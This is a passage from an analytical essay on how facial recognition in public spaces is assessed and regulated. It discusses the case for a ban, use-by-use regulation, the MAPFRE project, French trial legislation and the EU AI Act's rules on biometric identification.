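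Castelluccia and Le Métayer base their criticism on the condition about accustoming people to surveillance, where the evidence is weakest. La Quadrature du Net feared that trials would make the technology seem ordinary, but nobody appears to have measured whether the carnival changed visitors' attitudes. The case is much stronger on independence and prejudgement, because the mayor had already argued in *Le Monde* two months earlier for using the technology.

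Other trials resembled the one in Nice. In 2019 the Brussels football club RWDM began a year-long trial of a fast entrance for about 500 season-ticket holders who had agreed to take part. The supplier hoped to prove that its system worked and sell it to festivals and airports. When Lequesne Roth and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody had published an impact assessment or any results.

### The argument for a ban

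If facial recognition should never enter public life, better trials are beside the point. Woodrow Hartzog, an American law professor, called it "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented" in an essay with Evan Selinger. The British civil liberties group Liberty called it "arsenic in the water of democracy". Together with the worry about expansion, which Castelluccia and Le Métayer attribute to opponents more generally, the argument runs as follows:

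1. Even accurate facial recognition makes people less free in public.
2. Uses that begin within narrow limits expand.
3. Safeguards will not prevent expansion and misuse.
4. The resulting harm to society is greater than the benefits of the acceptable uses.
5. The state should therefore ban the technology instead of regulating it.

Hartzog supports the first premise by noting that facial recognition is invisible, ubiquitous and opaque, and that databases already hold large numbers of photographs. People who know this may feel watched everywhere. At the conference Becuywe describes, Hannah Couchman of Liberty said such surveillance changes how people act and so affects the right to protest. She added that even perfect software could harm people of colour, because the police could use it to watch them more than others.

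The premise is plausible, but the research that Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite on such chilling effects concerns people's behaviour on Wikipedia and Facebook. Researchers could separately test whether face-scanning cameras keep people away from demonstrations. By the Inria report's own standard, this part of the case for a ban belongs in the second class.

The evidence for expansion is more direct. France created its national DNA database, FNAEG, in 1998 for people convicted of extremely serious crimes, such as the murder of a child accompanied by rape or torture. Parliament extended it through several laws, and by 2018 it held nearly three million profiles. According to Castelluccia and Le Métayer, this can happen without much resistance because each step is small and looks like a natural development, and because people tend to prefer an immediate benefit, however minor, to avoiding a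 serious but uncertain harm.

FNAEG shows that a narrow legal purpose can be widened even when parliament controls it. But it is one example, and people remember it because it grew, so it does not show that expansion is inevitable. A fair test would also look for databases that stayed within their original limits. The extensions were not necessarily all wrong either, because legislators may have decided that solving more crimes was worth it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer take the slippery slope argument seriously but want its supporters to describe each step concretely.

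A French case that came to light after the Inria report bears on the third premise. La Quadrature du Net (2024) recounts that the national police acquired video analysis software from Briefcam in 2015 and the gendarmerie did so in 2017. The news outlet Disclose, rather than a routine control, later revealed that the software's facial recognition function had been in use, and the interior minister ordered an inquiry by three inspectorates. The case supports distrust of the safeguards that existed at the time, but it does not show whether the independent oversight and deterrent sanctions that Castelluccia and Le Métayer demand would have worked.

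A police force that ignores the limits on a software function might also ignore a ban. Supporters of a ban can answer that it is easier to check, because nobody has to judge whether a particular search was justified, and that it would discourage purchases of such software.

No study can settle the fourth premise. Couchman said that facial recognition would "always be disproportionate" even if its makers dealt with every other question. Someone who puts more value than she does on making arrests faster or finding missing children can accept her facts and still reject her conclusion.

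A ban on face recognition alone would also leave other ways to follow people. The inspectorates' report on Briefcam included a case in which the police singled out and arrested a person based on an item of clothing alone. Castelluccia and Le Métayer warn that a focus on faces should not distract from tracking and profiling by other means, or from the question of whether governments and companies should build huge databases of personal information at all.

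### Judging the risk to society as a whole

Castelluccia and Le Métayer answer the argument for a ban by changing the order of the debate. Society should examine systemic risk first, and use the four levels for individual projects only if it does not decide on a general ban. They ask people to imagine that no technical, legal or social obstacle stops the spread of facial recognition, and then to answer five questions:

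1. What effects could widespread use have on society?
2. Are those effects desirable?
3. Can people prevent or reduce the bad effects and strengthen the good ones?
4. In light of these answers, should the state ban the technology, wholly or partly?
5. If not, what principles and safeguards should limit its uncontrolled expansion?

The answers can include benefits as well as harms. Castelluccia and Le Métayer borrow a scenario from the anthropologist Judith Donath, in which augmented reality glasses identify everyone in the street. Nobody would be a complete stranger, so some people might feel safer or meet others with similar tastes. But people could also see a passer-by's criminal record or religion, and those who wished to remain unidentified might attract suspicion, as people with covered faces sometimes do now. In this scenario citizens watch each other, and a ban that applied only to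 the police would not prevent that.

It makes sense to ask these questions before any project is proposed, because assessing projects one at a time can leave out their combined effect. Suppose a town has ten public places and considers facial recognition for each in turn. The first nine analysts can all truthfully write that people who object can go somewhere else, but after the tenth approval no public place is left without it. Comparing each project with the situation just before it would show only a small change, even though the ten approvals together ended the possibility of moving about anonymously.

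The five questions draw attention to systemic risk but are not yet a method for assessing it. At the four levels, Castelluccia and Le Métayer tell the analyst what to describe, which alternatives to consider and when to stop. For systemic risk, they do not explain how to measure the technology's spread, what period to judge it over or how much in total is too much. They also assume that nothing stops the spread, so they do not assess how likely it is.

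An analyst could fill part of this gap by estimating what share of a town's streets, stations and shops a person can use without a face scan, and repeating the estimate whenever someone proposes a new system. That would require a list of existing systems, but Reichel told the conference that there was no comprehensive overview of who was using facial recognition or for exactly what purposes.

The Greens/EFA study is an example of a more decisive overall assessment. It puts the burden of proof on whoever restricts a right. It tests whether biometric surveillance is necessary and proportionate, then examines wider risks, including self-censorship and theft of biometric data. It finds that public authorities have not shown that their measures work, and recommends an immediate moratorium that would cover facial recognition in publicly accessible places.

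The rule about the burden of proof largely determines the conclusion here, because missing evidence counts against the technology if supporters must prove the benefits, and in its favour if opponents must prove the harm. The five questions include no such rule. But the study also asserts that departing from its legal principles leads inexorably to totalitarianism, and Castelluccia and Le Métayer want people to break down and test sweeping forecasts of this kind.

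### The case for regulating each use

Opponents of a general ban argue that "facial recognition" covers too many different things to be judged together. Like the CNIL, CNPEN (2024), the French national committee on digital ethics, favours judging each use separately. Karine Dognin-Sauze, who co-wrote its opinion, said that assessment must fit each context and avoid hasty generalisations. The committee also recommended that operators state every purpose explicitly. Its English text, *Ethical Issues of Facial, Posture and Behavioural Recognition Technologies* (2025), acknowledges that some applications could benefit society as a whole while others raise legitimate concerns about civil liberties.

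This position offers a good argument against the broadest form of the ban. Hartzog's concerns about invisible and ubiquitous surveillance apply to cameras that search a crowd, but hardly to a phone that compares its owner's face with a locally stored photograph. The CNIL also reached different verdicts on airport borders and school gates, which suggests that approving one use need not lead to approving the next.

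Courts can make the same distinctions. Tony Porter, then Britain's Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had supported the South Wales Police in a court case that they won in 2019. He stressed at the conference that the judgment applied only to the facts before the court and gave no general permission. He supported judging individual cases, but he also thought that the police lacked adequate training and a clear enough law.

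The weakness is that each regulator or court considers only the case in front of it. The CNIL shared this worry. According to Lequesne Roth and colleagues, it wanted public authorities to draw red lines before any experiment began, then consider individual projects only within those lines.

Winston Maxwell and David Bounie of Télécom Paris (2020) proposed a partial ban. It would prohibit remote identification of individuals except by police or intelligence services under the control of judges, and only when justified by a specific law and a particularly serious threat such as terrorism. This answers the objection that a total ban would also prohibit harmless uses, but it does not address the concerns of those who distrust the police most, because the police are covered by the exception.

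A partial ban can also have paradoxical effects. Castelluccia and Le Métayer give the example of San Francisco, where the police could not use facial recognition to look for a suspect after a shooting, but a shopkeeper could use it to analyse customers' behaviour.

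## How the method was used and received

Few researchers took up the method. The position paper was one of 12 that the Annual Privacy Forum accepted from 59 submissions in 2020, but by May 2025 Crossref, a registry that counts citations between scholarly publications, had recorded four citations of it. That count excludes citations in most government reports and citations of the longer Inria report, which practitioners would be more likely to use. No public authority or company appears to have used the method's four levels in a published assessment of a real system.

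Others recommended impact assessments without drawing on this method. In 2021 Denise Almeida, Konstantin Shmarko and Elizabeth Lomas compared American, EU and British rules on facial recognition and called for assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights, but did not cite Castelluccia and Le Métayer. Urban Agenda for the EU (2021), a report from a programme in which cities work with governments and the European Commission, discusses what a data protection impact assessment for facial recognition should contain and when the law requires one.

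In a June 2020 report, the think tank Renaissance Numérique described facial recognition as already relatively well regulated, but found that European countries applied the rules unevenly and struggled to enforce them. If this diagnosis is right, a better method of analysis will achieve little until regulators enforce the existing law. The think tank also wanted European technical standards, because NIST dominated the international ones.

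### The MAPFRE project

Castelluccia and Le Métayer themselves did the most to continue the work. In June 2021 they began a study of facial recognition in European public spaces with Theodore Christakis, who led it, and Karine Bannelier, both law professors at Université Grenoble Alpes. The project, MAPFRE, was to produce six reports and a detailed analysis of 25 cases. The first report came out in May 2022.

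Like Castelluccia and Le Métayer in 2020, Christakis and colleagues complained that the public debate was imprecise. But they studied systems that organisations had used or planned, whereas Castelluccia and Le Métayer had used an invented railway as their example.

MAPFRE also uses a different classification from the 2020 report, which distinguished authentication, identification and tracking. The three main functions it distinguishes are verification (another name for authentication), identification and face analysis, which covers software that tries to detect emotions or sort people into categories without establishing who they are. It also divides public spaces into open ones such as streets, restricted ones such as stadiums that require a ticket, and closed ones such as schools. The invented railway's platforms would count as restricted. The project leaves out online services, so it would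 not cover ALICEM.

For each of the 25 cases, the researchers answered a long questionnaire. Many of its questions match concerns in the 2020 report:

- How does a person get into the database, and how can that person get out?
- Did the operator consider less intrusive means?
- How easy is it to fool the system?
- Did independent outsiders evaluate it, and did they do so in a laboratory or in the field?
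- Did anyone measure its effect on the final aim, such as reducing crime?

The MAPFRE researchers ask every question in the questionnaire about every case, whereas an analysis using the four levels can stop partway. They ask what the operator's aim is but not whether it deserves priority. The section on rights begins with the legal basis, which the 2020 method largely left aside. The questionnaire has no ethical matrix and no questions about costs, jobs or systemic risk.

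These changes suit a project that describes existing systems and compares the views of regulators and courts. They also mean that MAPFRE did not test whether the four levels help people make better decisions. To test that, someone would have to use the method on a real proposal before the decision, ideally while a second team assessed the same proposal with an ordinary DPIA.

The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. Christakis and colleagues looked for important and representative cases that were comparable across countries and for which they could find documents, regulators' opinions or court decisions. This selection suits a study of how regulators reason. But a system that provoked a complaint usually leaves more documents than one that nobody noticed, so the 25 cases cannot show how often facial recognition in Europe is lawful or useful.

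MAPFRE applied the demand for precision to supporters of a ban. Christakis and colleagues criticised the studies commissioned by the Greens/EFA group for including cases unrelated to facial recognition in public spaces, such as online public services and identity documents. They also found an ambiguity in a June 2021 joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, which called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public "in any context". Read literally, this would prohibit a gate that checks a ticket holder's face, but the preceding paragraph concerned only live identification by the police.

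Castelluccia became a member of the CNIL in August 2021, two months after MAPFRE began. According to the first MAPFRE report, the work took place at Inria and the Grenoble AI institute, independently of his activity at the CNIL. His appointment does not show that the CNIL adopted the method. The CNIL had called for a use-by-use approach in November 2019, and MAPFRE follows the CNIL's reasoning, according to the project itself, so the documented influence is the CNIL's influence on the project.

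### The French debate on trials

While the first MAPFRE report was in press, French senators unanimously adopted a report recommending a law to allow three years of experiments with facial recognition. One of its rapporteurs named counter-terrorism, the protection of major sports sites and police checks against the criminal database as possible uses. Christakis and colleagues added a note on the proposal before publication. The MAPFRE reports came too late to influence the senators' report, but they described it as one of a series of similar proposals.

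In May 2021 the deputy Didier Baichère introduced a bill for scientific trials of four kinds of use: access control, security, marketing and health. The bill provided for an oversight committee and a consultation of citizens, which makes it the closest French attempt to legislate for the kind of trial Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted. Parliament did not adopt it. In a September 2021 report for the prime minister, another deputy, Jean-Michel Mis, recommended that France run trials of live facial recognition modelled on the Nice carnival test. Mis either did not know of Castelluccia and Le Métayer's criticism of that test or did not accept it.

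MAPFRE also explained that supporters wanted a special law because, without one, every French trial in a public space had relied on participants' consent, and the CNIL had often stopped such trials. Opponents had reason to distrust the proposals, because civil society groups in several countries suspected that trials served to improve the product and win over the public, with little scientific purpose.

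Politics probably mattered more than either argument. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, announced that the 2024 Paris Olympics would not use facial recognition, and doubted that France could have debated it calmly during a presidential election. The Senate passed a bill based on its report in June 2023, but the bill has not become law.

### Other ways of judging proportionality

In its eighth opinion, published in 2024, the French digital ethics committee judged each use in its context and asked operators to state every purpose, as the method does. The opinion also covers software that recognises posture and behaviour, which Castelluccia and Le Métayer did not analyse. Christakis was a member of the committee when the first MAPFRE report appeared. He could have carried ideas between the two projects, but his membership does not show that the method influenced the opinion.

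In 2024 Pablo Negri, Isabelle Hupont and Emilia Gómez proposed a framework for deciding whether it is proportionate to use facial recognition to find particular people in a crowd. The user estimates factors such as the number of people present and the harm the wanted person could do, then plots the case on a graph of ethical cost against security gain. A search for an armed attacker in a small station would be easier to justify than a search for a pickpocket in a full stadium.

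The graph is quicker than the public deliberation that Castelluccia and Le Métayer recommend, and it lets a police force treat similar cases alike. But like any numerical score, it depends on weights somebody chooses. The framework also starts from a proposal to use facial recognition, so it mainly addresses the question asked at level three. It would not show that luggage scanners were a better way to protect the trains. Hupont and Gómez had reviewed a draft of the first MAPFRE report, so they knew Castelluccia and Le Métayer's later work, but this is no evidence that they drew on the 2020 method.

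### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, prohibits the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for people suspected of serious crimes listed in the Act. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law.

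Each use then needs permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority, which the police may seek afterwards in urgent cases. The police must target specific people and limit the search in time and place. They must also weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against the consequences for everyone's rights. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025. They meet several of Castelluccia and Le Métayer's demands, since legislators have settled in advance which purposes are acceptable and someone outside the police must approve each search.

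If the invented railway's cameras scanned everyone on a station concourse against a general police list, they would clearly conflict with the ban in Article 5. But travellers knowingly stop at the platform gates and present their faces, and the Act defines remote identification as taking place without a person's active involvement. The railway could therefore argue that the ban does not cover its gates, even though they would end anonymous travel just as effectively.

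Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk AI systems. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. This covers much of what an analyst would write at level four, but it does not require a comparison with alternatives or evidence that the system will achieve its aim. A railway could therefore complete the assessment without considering luggage scanners, although comparing alternatives decided the 2020 report's main example.

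This duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, changed the timetable. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics.

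The police are a partial exception. Article 5, which is not delayed, allows them to use live identification only if they have completed a rights assessment, but the article that lists what the assessment must contain has been postponed.

The delay also affects record-keeping. From December 2027, a remote identification system must automatically record when it was used, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who checked the result. This is close to the record that Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted, but leaves out the purpose of each search and the proof of authorisation.

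Most of the new rules do not apply to authentication, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity. The office door with a central database of employees' faces would therefore not count as a high-risk biometric system. The employer would still have to comply with the GDPR, because the Act leaves EU data protection law in force (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

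### The missing reference method and certification

Castelluccia and Le Métayer also called for an official reference method for impact analyses, which the EU has not adopted. The AI Act requires the European Commission's AI Office to write a template questionnaire for rights assessments, which would make the assessments easier to compare. But a template based on Article 27 would have the same gap as the article. To serve as a reference method, the template would have to specify which alternatives to examine, what evidence to accept and when to reject a project.

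Certification has advanced further, at least in law. Under the AI Act, a supplier of remote identification software must show that its product meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The supplier can check this itself if it fully applies official European standards; otherwise an outside body must examine the product.

Most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on how suppliers manage quality. The amending law gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement.

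Even a complete set of standards would cover only part of the analysis. The railway could use a certificate to confirm that a product's error rates are acceptable and its records secure, which are level four questions, but not to establish that checking faces is a good way to prevent attacks.

### French law and the missing protocol for trials

A French law of 19 May 2023 authorised a trial of software that detects events such as suspicious crowd movements on surveillance cameras, in preparation for the Paris Olympics. The software may not use biometric identification, biometric data or facial recognition, and it may not automatically link its results to other files of personal data. It can only alert an operator to the events it was programmed to detect. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale that would have extended similar rules to shops repeated these limits.

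The CNIL also treats "augmented" cameras and facial recognition separately. In a legal note on the cameras, the CNIL (2024) explained that using them on public roads requires an act of parliament, and that facial recognition falls under a different legal regime.

Parliament has since extended the video trial twice, first to 2027 and then, in the 2026 public order law known as RIPOST, to the end of 2030. According to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the second extension strictly preserved the trial's purposes. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) stresses how much else changed. The original trial covered events such as concerts and football matches. The new law adds the surroundings of buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, and allows authorisations of up to three months, which the authorities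 can renew while the threat lasts.

Both descriptions can be true, because a system can spread to more places and run for longer without changing its purpose. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, and it resembles the growth of the DNA database FNAEG. But facial recognition has remained excluded through both extensions. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that video analysis expands than that facial recognition will follow.

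The exclusion applies only to the software under trial. CaraComp, a facial recognition vendor, points out in *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026) that the police can still search TAJ with a face from recorded footage. The CNIL (2024) examined police video software after Disclose's revelations about Briefcam. It found that the police and gendarmerie were not using augmented cameras live. It accepted the analysis of recordings in judicial investigations, provided that the police followed the code of criminal procedure and declared the software to the authority.

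There is still no general protocol for trials. The AI Act contains part of one, for suppliers that test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. These suppliers need an approved plan that sets out the objectives, method, place, population and duration. A test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must consent, except in some police tests where asking them would prevent the test. If these rules had existed in 2019, the organisers in Nice would have had to define their experiment more precisely. But the rules do not require an independent third party to validate the results, or anyone to measure whether the system reduces crime.

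The French video trial shows why the criteria for success matter. Its evaluation committee doubted that the software was effective, but Parliament extended the trial. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the committee would continue its work.
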